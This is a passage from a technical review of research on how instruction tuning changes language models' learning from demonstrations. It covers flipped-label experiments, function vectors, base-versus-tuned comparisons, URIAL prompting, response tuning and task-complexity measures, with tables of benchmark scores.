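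With foo/bar labels, Flan-PaLM-8B scored 9.6 percentage points higher than PaLM-8B on average and nearly matched PaLM-62B. The difference was smaller for the larger models. If the results are treated as independent samples, chance could account for a difference of about 6 points over the six datasets in this comparison, so the average gain is probably real.

The effect varied widely between datasets, though. Flan-PaLM-8B was 28 points better than PaLM-8B on film reviews, but 23 points worse at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. With 100 items per dataset, chance could produce differences of about 14 points, so both differences are probably real too. Flan-PaLM also scored close to zero on most datasets when it had only one demonstration per class. Jerry Wei and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that it was giving answers other than "foo" and "bar". The problem disappeared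 with two or more demonstrations per class.

The base models were better at following flipped labels. When all the labels in the prompt were flipped, PaLM's accuracy, measured against the normal labels, fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. If PaLM's accuracy with normal labels in the prompt was 90%, for example, a score of 31% would mean that it followed the flipped rule about 74% of the time. On every dataset tested, each Flan-PaLM model stuck to the labels' normal meanings more than the PaLM model of the same size.

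Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthened both the ability to learn input-label mappings and the use of semantic priors, but strengthened the use of priors more. The experiment doesn't show whether Flan-PaLM had stronger priors than PaLM, which would change the starting odds in the odds calculation, or relied on its priors more, which would make each demonstration count for less.

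These results may not carry over to Self-Instruct, because Flan-PaLM's training prompts included demonstrations and Self-Instruct's did not. The improvement with foo/bar labels could have come from practice with those demonstrations, in which case there is no reason to expect it from Self-Instruct. The stronger priors are more likely to carry over, because labels nearly always have their ordinary meanings in both kinds of training, so the model doesn't learn to ignore those meanings. Symbol tuning, a later method, trains on demonstrations with arbitrary labels for this reason. Self-Instruct could even strengthen priors more, since its prompts contain no demonstrations that the model could use to predict the output. No experiment described here directly tests whether either effect occurs with Self-Instruct.

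### Flipped labels in newer models

A more recent comparison points the same way for a different family of models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and its Instruct version, which had also had preference training. On datasets with two labels, accuracy after eight demonstrations was:

| Dataset | Base, normal | Base, flipped | Instruct, normal | Instruct, flipped |
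|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.9 | 37.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.2 | 41.1 | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 75.2 | 34.6 | 66.8 | 53.7 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 77.3 | 60.1 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 71.1 | 54.4 | 64.6 | 44.7 |

By the formula, the base model followed the flipped rule on 65% of the SST-2 items, and the Instruct model followed it on 53%. The base model also followed it more often than the Instruct model on IMDB, ETHOS and QQP, but less often on MRPC.

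Krishna Kumar's conclusion that small models cannot learn flipped labels at all is based on a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. This rate would be zero for any model, because it counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible. The accuracy figures show partial success, and the base model's accuracy on SST-2 was still falling quickly, from 66.4% with four flipped demonstrations to 37.4% with eight.

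The prompts also began with an ordinary instruction, such as to classify a review as POS or NEG, so the flipped demonstrations contradicted the instruction as well as the usual meanings of the labels. When the Instruct model kept to the normal labels, it was arguably following the instruction. The test is therefore less suitable than the PaLM experiment for distinguishing strong priors from instruction following.

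The QQP results show how demonstrations can help a model recognise a task without overriding its priors. The Instruct model got 40.6% of the items right without demonstrations and 71.6% right after eight demonstrations, all wrongly labelled.

How easily a model learns flipped labels also depends on the task. In the earlier study by Jerry Wei and colleagues, even small models followed flipped labels when separating subjective from objective sentences. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) similarly found that models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters could learn flipped labels on some tasks. But *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, prompting alone worked very badly and fine-tuning worked much better. Scale helps, but there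 does not seem to be one size above which models can override their priors.

### Do instructions and demonstrations have the same effect inside a model?

Min and colleagues guessed that instructions and demonstrations play much the same role, since both prompt a model to use abilities it already has. If so, training a model to respond to instructions might also strengthen the mechanism it uses for demonstrations.

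In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this with function vectors. A function vector is a pattern of activity that makes a model perform a particular task, such as naming a country's capital, when researchers add it to the model's internal state. Researchers find one by examining the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

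They first run the model on prompts with ten demonstrations of a task $t$ and record the average output $\bar a^{\,t}$ of each head $a$. They then shuffle the labels to get an uninformative prompt $\tilde p$, and run the model again with one head's output replaced by its recorded average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

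Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's probability for the first token of $y$. The function vector is the sum of the recorded averages for the 20 heads that score highest across tasks. Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions, using unrelated text or instructions for other tasks as the uninformative prompts.

In the best models, when a prompt had neither an instruction nor demonstrations, adding an instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the instruction vectors came mostly from different attention heads than the demonstration vectors. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven in common in the three-billion-parameter Llama models and only four in the eight-billion-parameter ones. This is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would share fewer than one on average.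 The models therefore seem to use different but overlapping mechanisms for the two kinds of prompt.

Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests they carry different information. But in some cases adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit may come simply from making a larger change.

Demonstration vectors worked in both base and instruction-tuned models, while instruction vectors generally worked better after tuning. In the OLMo 2 models, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, instruction vectors improved after supervised tuning and again after preference training, but hardly at all after reinforcement learning. The attention heads that responded to demonstrations changed little. This evidence suggests that instruction tuning mostly adds or strengthens the model's ability to identify a task from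 an instruction, and leaves the existing mechanism for demonstrations largely intact.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more overlap when they looked for a different kind of head. They identified the words that each head's output made most likely, and picked out the heads whose words described the task. One head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced "cities" both when an instruction asked for the capital of Japan and when the prompt gave pairs of countries and capitals. On average, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of these heads. Adding demonstrations generally activated more of them, or activated them more strongly, and accuracy also rose.

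The two results are compatible, because a model could work out the task in different ways and still reach the same description of it. Yang and colleagues also defined these heads fairly loosely, counting a head if at least one of its ten most likely words matched a list of terms for the task in at least 10% of the prompts. These heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other mechanisms must matter too.

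Both studies mainly used simple tasks that the models already knew, such as naming capitals and antonyms, so their results concern how a model recognises a task. A model could keep this mechanism through instruction tuning and still become worse at following flipped labels, as Flan-PaLM did.

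## Why instruction-tuned models often beat their base models

Whether an instruction-tuned model beats its base model often depends on which of them gets demonstrations. The scores already given for GPT-3 and InstructGPT-001 on the 119 Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks show this when put side by side:

| Model | Definition only | Definition and two demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 | 45.0 |
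| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 52.1 |

InstructGPT-001 leads GPT-3 by 34.0 points when neither model gets demonstrations and by 7.1 when both do. When only GPT-3 gets them, it leads by roughly 4.2 points.

An instruction-tuned model can be compared with its base model in three ways, and an explanation for one result may not hold for the others. The zero-shot comparison gives both models only the instruction, and measures how much tuning helps a model respond to it. Giving both models demonstrations shows whether tuning adds anything that demonstrations do not, and giving them only to the base model shows whether tuning can replace them.

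### The same comparisons in newer models

Zero-shot results for newer models are mixed. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, asked models about the US population, for example whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and compared each model's answer probabilities with survey data. Instruction tuning helped some models and hurt others, with no substantial change overall. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, found that base models did better on grade-school mathematics, although they sampled the two kinds of model differently.

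Tuning can still help when both the base and tuned models get demonstrations. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) had models detect posts and search results that promote illegal goods and services. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the item being checked. The tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen all did better than their base versions.

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, gave demonstrations only to the base models. They did their own instruction tuning, so they knew which tasks the tuned models had practised. They tuned 90 models in all, starting from Mistral 7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. In the main experiments, each model trained for one epoch on 20,000 examples from 37 of the tasks used for FLAN. There were five settings:

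| Setting | Model | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base Direct | Base | None |
| Gold-Pipeline | Base | Real demonstrations from the task's training data |
| FLAN Direct | Instruction-tuned | None |
| SampleGen Direct | Tuned to write two examples of the task before answering | None |
| SampleGen-Pipeline | Base | Examples written by the SampleGen model |

The SampleGen settings help separate understanding a task from solving it. If a base model does well with examples that SampleGen wrote, SampleGen must have understood the instruction well enough to illustrate it, whether or not it can solve the task.

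With LLaMA-2 13B, the ordinary tuned model beat the base model with real demonstrations on 12 of 21 tasks. These six results show how much the outcome varied:

| Task | In the tuning data? | Base, no demonstrations | Base, demonstrations | Tuned, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | Yes | 33.9 | 37.0 | 80.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Yes | 41.8 | 65.1 | 82.3 |
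| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | Only related tasks | 51.5 | 51.3 | 61.7 |
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | No | 36.9 | 63.7 | 61.1 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | No | 0.7 | 58.2 | 51.0 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | No | 14.6 | 14.0 | 13.2 |

Guessing would score about 33 on SNLI and SocialIQA, 50 on BoolQ and QNLI, and 14 on the shuffled objects.

### Knowing what an answer looks like

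Tuned models may do better because they have learned to answer in the expected form and then stop. This probably accounts for much of the 33-point gain from Self-Instruct. If this were the only reason, the advantage should disappear when the form of the answer doesn't matter.

The test by Plečko and colleagues comes close to this. They labelled the possible answers A, B and so on, and looked only at the probabilities of those letters. In their example, a model gives "A" (yes) a probability of 0.01 and "B" (no) a probability of 0.03. They score this as

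$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.03}=25\%$$

for "yes". The other 96% of the probability is on text that isn't an answer at all, but it doesn't affect the score. A base model that would hardly ever produce one of the letters can therefore do as well as a model that always does. With this source of error removed, tuning made little difference. However, the best tuned model averaged only 22 points out of 100 on the simpler questions, so the test may also have been too hard to reveal much of a difference.

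How a grading program extracts answers can matter just as much. Munjal and colleagues used two graders on the same set of mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The tuned Llama 3 70B led its base model by 7.2 points under the standard grader but by only 3.6 under one that handled mathematical notation better. The tuned Kimi-K2, a model of about a trillion parameters, led by 0.4 points under the standard grader and trailed by 0.4 under the other. The standard grader doesn't always favour the tuned model, though. The base Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under the standard grader and by 0.8 under the other.

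Sampling settings also affect the gap between base and tuned models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested Mistral-7B-v0.2 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended questions and their follow-ups out of 10. At temperature 0, with a penalty for repetition, the base model scored 6.61 on the initial questions without any demonstrations. Higher temperatures could make its answers much worse, whereas the tuned model did about equally well at every setting. Tuning seems to lower the probability of the many unlikely continuations that can ruin an answer. A comparison at temperature 1 would therefore exaggerate how much more the tuned model knows.

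Learning the form of an answer can't explain the whole gap. On SNLI, the base model scored only 37.0, against 80.7 for the tuned model, even though it was given demonstrations with the permitted labels. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also used a lenient scoring method that matched each response to the closest answer option, so a little extra wording should not have lowered the base model's score by 44 points.

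Tuned models can also answer in the wrong format. In the same study, the tuned Mistral model sometimes listed every answer option and put a tick emoji beside the one it chose, which made its answers hard to score. Wu and colleagues dropped the tuned two-billion-parameter Gemma model from their study because it failed to give a permitted label in up to 59% of cases.

### Practice with demonstrations

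Some tuned models have practised using demonstrations. *MetaICL* (2021) describes the simplest version. For each training example, the researchers pick a task and draw $k+1$ solved examples from it. The first $k$ go into the prompt as demonstrations, and the model has to predict the output of the last one:

$$L=-\log p_\theta\big(y_{k+1}\mid x_1,y_1,\ldots,x_k,y_k,x_{k+1}\big)$$

With $k=16$, for instance, the prompt contains 16 solved cases and the model answers a seventeenth. The task changes from one training prompt to the next, so the model has to infer it from the prompt. The test uses the same layout with tasks that were not in the training data. Even without written instructions, a model trained this way did better on new tasks than a model trained to follow instructions zero-shot, and adding instructions improved it further. Google's later Flan Collection mixes zero-shot and few-shot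 prompts in its training data.

Practice with demonstrations during tuning could explain why a tuned model beats its base model when both get demonstrations. The clearest case is the three-billion-parameter model from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which used demonstrations much better when its training prompts had also contained them. Such practice may also have contributed to InstructGPT-001's 7.1-point lead, because OpenAI's contractors wrote some of their prompts as an instruction followed by several solved examples. Wu and colleagues couldn't isolate this effect because they compared released models that differ from their base versions in many other ways.

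Practice with demonstrations has little to do with zero-shot gains. Self-Instruct raised GPT-3's zero-shot score without a single demonstration in the training prompts.

It is also unclear what the practice teaches. Random labels hardly affected MetaICL, and in one of the two versions Min and colleagues tested, replacing the demonstration inputs with unrelated text had almost no effect either. But keeping the format of the demonstrations mattered even more than it did for other models. The training may therefore make a model better at picking up the format and the set of possible answers, but not at learning a new rule. That could be enough for the tuned model to beat its base model when both get demonstrations with ordinary labels.

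### Practice with similar tasks

A tuned model may also do well because it has trained on similar tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues grouped some of their test tasks by how close they were to the tuning data. The tuned model's average score above guessing was highest on tasks it had trained on, lower on related tasks, and lowest on unrelated ones.

This pattern alone is weak evidence, because the unrelated tasks might simply be harder. A base model given demonstrations provides a check, since it has had no practice with any of the tasks. For LLaMA-2 13B, the published scores give these averages, in points above guessing:

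| Tasks | Base, demonstrations | Tuned, no demonstrations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the tuning data (MNLI, SNLI, BoolQ, Winogrande) | 7.8 | 33.5 | +25.7 |
| Related to it (QNLI, StoryCloze, WSC273) | 13.8 | 18.6 | +4.8 |
| Unrelated (SocialIQA, GSM8K and four others) | 12.6 | 9.4 | −3.1 |

The base model did somewhat better on the unrelated tasks than on the tasks in the tuning data, so difficulty can't explain why the tuned model did worse on the unrelated ones. When only the base model is given demonstrations, most of the tuned model's lead comes from tasks in its tuning data, and the lead disappears on unrelated tasks.

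Bigoulaeva and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, with QNLI and MNLI as targets. Both are inference tasks, about how one text bears on another. They tuned LLaMA-2 13B on four different mixtures:

- the target task itself and every other kind of task, but no other inference tasks
- a different inference task and every other kind of task
- every kind of task except inference
- text-generation tasks only

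Scores on the target rose as the training data got closer to it, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because they had only two target tasks, which seems right, since even a large effect might not reach significance with so few. The test therefore doesn't establish the effect, but it is only weak evidence against it. The trend also appeared in LLaMA-2 7B but not in Mistral, whose extra text and emojis made its scores unreliable.

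Results from later models offer some indirect support. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares base and tuned Qwen3 models on two small grammar tasks. The base models did slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", a task that resembles ordinary text. The tuned models did much better at choosing between "is" and "are", which required some arithmetic, a focus of Qwen3's later training. The researchers think the difference comes mainly from the training data, but two tasks can't rule out other explanations.

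Instruction tuning can raise zero-shot scores even on tasks that are neither in the tuning data nor closely related to it. For two such tasks, it raised LLaMA-2 13B's score from 36.9 to 61.1 on SocialIQA and from 0.7 to 51.0 on GSM8K. Giving the base model demonstrations instead raised both scores at least as much.

### Bringing out what the base model can already do

GSM8K gives the clearest evidence that tuning can bring out an existing ability. Without demonstrations, the base LLaMA-2 13B solved fewer than 1% of the problems. It solved 58.2% with real demonstrations and 52.0% with demonstrations written by the SampleGen model. Its weights were the same each time, so the base model could already solve about half of these problems. Instruction tuning made this ability available without demonstrations.

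Bigoulaeva and colleagues make a much broader claim. They found a significant correlation between the scores of tuned models without demonstrations and those of base models with them, and they conclude that pretraining data limits both in a similar way. They measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the tasks from worst to best score:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

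Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $d_i$ is the difference between task $i$'s two ranks. For LLaMA-2 13B, the published averages for the 21 tasks give a correlation of about 0.68. SNLI alone accounts for a third of the total $\sum d_i^2$, because it is one of the base model's weakest tasks but one of the tuned model's strongest.

On the 14 tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, the correlation is still about 0.70 after subtracting the score for guessing, so it doesn't come from some tasks being easier to guess.

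Bigoulaeva and colleagues also changed the prompts to see whether the two kinds of model would respond differently. Both did badly on prompts in Scottish Gaelic, and both tended to get worse when neutral labels such as "Input 1" replaced meaningful ones such as "Premise". In their smaller set of experiments on inference tasks, the scores of the base model given SampleGen's examples correlated at 0.71 with the ordinary tuned model's scores, but at only 0.36 (not significant) with SampleGen's own.

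A correlation of this kind shows whether the two models score higher and lower on the same tasks, not how well either does, so it doesn't prove that they have the same limits. If tuning added 20 points to every task score, the order of the tasks would not change and the correlation would be exactly 1, even if the tuned model could do many things that the base model could not.

The same tasks can also be difficult for two models for reasons unrelated to their shared pretraining. GSM8K problems take several steps of arithmetic, and keeping track of seven shuffled objects is hard for almost any small model. Comparing a tuned LLaMA-2 with a base model from another family could test this. If that correlation were as high as the correlation between a tuned model and its own base, the latter would provide little evidence about what the two inherited from the same pretraining.

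Bigoulaeva and colleagues add that the tuned models could not solve any task that the base models failed to solve with demonstrations. This holds for the six unrelated tasks but not for all 21. On QNLI, the base model with demonstrations scored 51.3, close to guessing, while the tuned model scored 61.7 without having trained on that task. The tuned model may have learned a new skill from related tasks, or the base model may already have had the skill but needed a different prompt to use it.

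### Does tuning put a model in the same state as a demonstration?

If tuning and demonstrations bring out the same abilities, they might have similar effects inside the model. Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relationship Between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*, looked at the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. This is the list of numbers from which the model computes its next word. They recorded it in three conditions:

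- the base model with an instruction and a test sentence
- the same model with a demonstration added to the prompt
- the model after training on that demonstration, with the original prompt

With LLaMA-2 7B on a sentiment task, the demonstration and the training each changed the model's state almost completely. Each new state had a similarity of about 0 to the original, but a similarity of about 0.9 to the other. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is a kind of implicit instruction tuning.

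The similarity between the states may not justify such a strong conclusion. At the last token, the model is about to give a label. Both the demonstration and the training lead it to produce "positive" or "negative" next, so the states could be similar simply because the model has learned the same answer format in both cases. The two states also remained similar when the labels in the demonstration were wrong, although the results varied more.

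High similarity doesn't always mean a shared change. When the demonstration was an English-to-Czech translation and the test was still sentiment, all three states were similar, so the translation had hardly affected the model. LLaMA-2 13B showed the same pattern even with sentiment demonstrations. Training for ten epochs on one example is also very different from instruction tuning on thousands of varied tasks. The experiment supports a link between the two methods in a narrow case, but it can't show that ordinary instruction tuning works in the same way.

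### Is tuning only a matter of style?

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Their evidence was LIMA, a base model that became a strong instruction follower after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

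If tuning only changes style, a good prompt might have the same effect. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). Their 1,011-token prompt, URIAL, contains a set of rules and three demonstrations. Each demonstration answers a user's question as an assistant would, with a friendly opening, a list of points and a closing summary. On their own benchmark, the base Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for the officially tuned version.

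The result was less impressive on a standard benchmark and with more models. Zhao and colleagues compared base models using URIAL with the official tuned versions on MT-Bench:

| Model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
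| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL won on the first turn with Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which were in the original URIAL study. It lost on the first turn with the other seven models in the comparison and on the second turn with all nine.

The second turn is a harder test for URIAL because its demonstrations have only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below 7.73. Several of the official models also had preference training or reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

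A fairer test uses the same examples for prompting and training. Zhao and colleagues took examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality instructions and answers, and either put them in the prompt or trained on them. With Mistral, the two methods had nearly identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, after which training scored higher. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better for 3 to 30 examples, and training needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompts. Training was better on the second turn for both models, even though all the training examples had only one turn.

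This supports part of the hypothesis. A few demonstrations bring out much of the behaviour that tuning produces, so the base model must already be capable of it. But adding more than about 30 demonstrations to the prompt hardly helped, while adding more training examples continued to help. Tuning also improved follow-up conversations, even though the training examples contained none, so the model learned more than the examples' style.

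### Training on answers alone

An even simpler method trains the model only on good answers, without the instructions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues call this response tuning in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024). If a model trained this way follows instructions, it can't have learned from this training how instructions and answers go together.

A base model given a request for a tiramisu recipe may continue it with another request, such as one for a cake recipe. Instruction tuning could teach the model both that it should carry out the request and what a good response looks like. It trains $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of an answer given an instruction. Response tuning, which leaves out the instructions, trains only $p(y)$, the probability of the answer by itself.

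A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose that response tuning multiplies the probability of each text $y$ by a factor $r(y)$, which is large for text that looks like an answer and doesn't depend on the instruction $x$. Then

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{r(y)\,p_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}r(y')\,p_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)}$$

With invented starting probabilities, and a factor of 50 for recipes and 1 for everything else, the effect is large:

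| Continuation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A tiramisu recipe | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| A cake recipe | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Another request | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Other text | 0.29 | 0.05 |

After response tuning, the model usually gives the right recipe, although the tuning never linked the word "tiramisu" to anything. That link came from pretraining, which had already made the right recipe ten times as likely as the wrong one. Response tuning doesn't change that ratio, so in this toy model it can't make an answer fit its instruction any better.

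*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained in this way can indeed make effective use of instructions they receive later. The crux is how much they lose by not seeing instructions in training. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, trained models on LIMA's answers with shortened versions of the real instructions, with no instructions, or with random tokens in their place. Average scores on a mixture of question-answering, reasoning and mathematics tasks were:

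| Base model | Real instructions | No instructions | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.7 | 51.6 | 49.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.5 | 58.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 76.0 | 63.1 | 62.7 |

Real instructions helped every model, the largest one most. With Llama 3 8B, the whole benefit came from tasks where the model had to write its own answer. On multiple-choice tasks, it scored slightly higher after training without instructions (57.9) than with them (54.5). Without scores for the untuned models, we can't tell what share of the total gain comes from the answers alone.

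Zhao and colleagues found something similar with demonstrations in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 on the first turn of MT-Bench with no demonstrations, 6.83 with only the three URIAL answers, and 6.95 with the questions as well, so the answers alone provided most of the benefit. With six demonstrations, adding the questions made a larger difference, raising the score from 6.98 to 7.81. When the researchers paired each of the six answers with the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13. Mismatched answers to open-ended questions evidently do much more harm than random labels in classification, which do little.

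### Measuring how much information tuning adds

The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring how much information it takes to make a model good at a task. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a score of $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score with the model's help:

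$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all in compressed form. Its length doesn't include the model itself or standard software. The hypothesis is that, given a pretrained model, many difficult tasks need only a short program. No method is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so the researchers tried many and reported the best.

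Some programs were very short. None of the three pretrained models tested got more than 29.6% of GSM8K problems right unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of about 500 bytes raised the seven-billion-parameter version's BLEU score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4. It is hard to see how so little information could teach a model arithmetic or French, so these abilities must have come from pretraining.

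Higher scores sometimes required a much larger program. The three-billion-parameter SmolLM3 kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tested models after their full later training, which went beyond instruction tuning. For these models, a program of little more than a kilobyte was enough to get close to the best scores. This fits the idea that later training makes existing abilities easier to reach.

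Chen, Perin and colleagues had already tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025). They counted as superficial any gain a model could get by changing only its output layer. By this measure, much of the effect of tuning was superficial, especially for safety and avoiding toxic language, but reasoning tasks such as GSM8K also needed changes beyond the output layer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be easy to bring out even if it isn't accessible through the output layer. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, they found programs that were shorter and scored much higher than retraining the output layer.

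Their own results also contain some evidence against a purely superficial account. The best program for the pretrained SmolLM3 reached only 58.4% on GSM8K, even though the researchers had tried adapting the whole model. After later training, the best score was 82.8%. That training had included GSM8K's practice problems, so part of the 24-point difference probably comes from practice with the task.

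## When instruction tuning weakens learning from examples

Instruction tuning sometimes lowers a model's few-shot scores. This drop is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that has become worse at a task in general will also score lower with demonstrations.

Testing the model with and without demonstrations helps to separate the two. If $S_0$ is the score without demonstrations and $S_k$ the score with $k$ of them, the gain from demonstrations is

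$$G_k=S_k-S_0$$

An instruction-tuned model can gain less from examples without having become worse at learning from them. Two demonstrations raised GPT-3's score on Super-NaturalInstructions by 38.2 points and InstructGPT-001's by only 11.3, but InstructGPT-001 started much higher and still finished ahead. A few-shot score that falls while the zero-shot score holds steady or rises is stronger evidence that tuning weakened learning from examples. If both scores fall, the model may have become worse at the task itself.

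### LLaMA trained on the Self-Instruct data

The closest thing to a direct test is in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, where Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA base models on a dozen instruction datasets, one at a time. They used only supervised training, so later stages can't have affected the results. These are some of the few-shot scores for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | GSM8K, 8 demonstrations | BBH, 3 demonstrations | TyDiQA, 1 demonstration |
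|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Alpaca | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| Flan V2 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 |

BBH is a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages, and each question comes with a passage that contains the answer. Flan V2 is a sample of Google's Flan Collection. The demonstrations for GSM8K and BBH included worked reasoning.

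The Self-Instruct data lowered all three scores. The drop on GSM8K means little, because the researchers used only 200 of its problems and the model went from 29 right to 22. With so few problems, chance could produce a difference of 6 or 7 points. The drop of 8.6 points on BBH is more convincing.

Answer format probably explains some of the other drops. Alpaca's answers average 65 tokens, against 29 for Self-Instruct, and TyDiQA is scored by word overlap, which penalises long answers. When GPT-4 rewrote Alpaca's answers at an average of 162 tokens, the TyDiQA score fell further, to 23.5. But the demonstration in the prompt was meant to show the answer format, so a model that still writes too much has failed to learn that format from it.

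After training on Super-NaturalInstructions, the seven-billion-parameter model scored 37.4 on BBH when the demonstrations gave only answers, but 3.3 when they included the reasoning. Its training data had short, direct answers, and it apparently couldn't adapt to demonstrations that worked through a problem first. The 13-billion-parameter model did badly with both kinds of demonstration, so the short answers in the training data can't be the full explanation.

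The best evidence comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, because the team tested it both with and without demonstrations:

| Training data | 7B, none | 7B, five | 13B, none | 13B, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.5 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 46.4 |
| Self-Instruct | 35.6 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 32.1 |
| Alpaca | 41.6 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.9 |
| Open Assistant | 33.0 | 30.2 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
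| Super-NaturalInstructions | 44.1 | 43.5 | 49.7 | 50.3 |
| Flan V2 | 45.4 | 46.9 | 50.6 | 51.2 |

At 13 billion parameters, training on the Self-Instruct data lowered the model's zero-shot score by 11.9 points, more than it lowered any of the three few-shot scores in the first table. The model had evidently become worse overall, so its few-shot losses are weak evidence of how well it learns from demonstrations. Wang, Ivison and colleagues attribute the decline to the quality of the data, since the base GPT-3 that generated it was weaker than the models used to generate the other datasets.

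Tuning on the Self-Instruct data raised the smaller model's zero-shot score by 4.1 points and lowered its five-shot score by 1.1, although a drop that small could be chance. The effect was much clearer with Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, which raised the larger model's zero-shot score by one point and lowered its five-shot score by almost ten. Supervised tuning can therefore weaken a model's use of demonstrations without any reinforcement learning or preference training.

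Ten of the 14 tuned seven-billion-parameter models did worse on MMLU with demonstrations than without them. The other four had all trained on data from the Flan Collection, which mixes zero-shot and few-shot prompts. Training with demonstrations may have prevented the drop, but so may the collection's many research tasks in a format like MMLU's. At 13 billion parameters, only five of the ten models trained without Flan Collection data did worse with demonstrations, but none of the 14 tuned models gained as much from demonstrations as the base model did.

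GPT-3 generated the data used to train LLaMA, so this was not self-generation. LLaMA would not necessarily have made the same mistakes as GPT-3, so training on those mistakes could harm LLaMA more than it would harm GPT-3.

### Models trained on their own data

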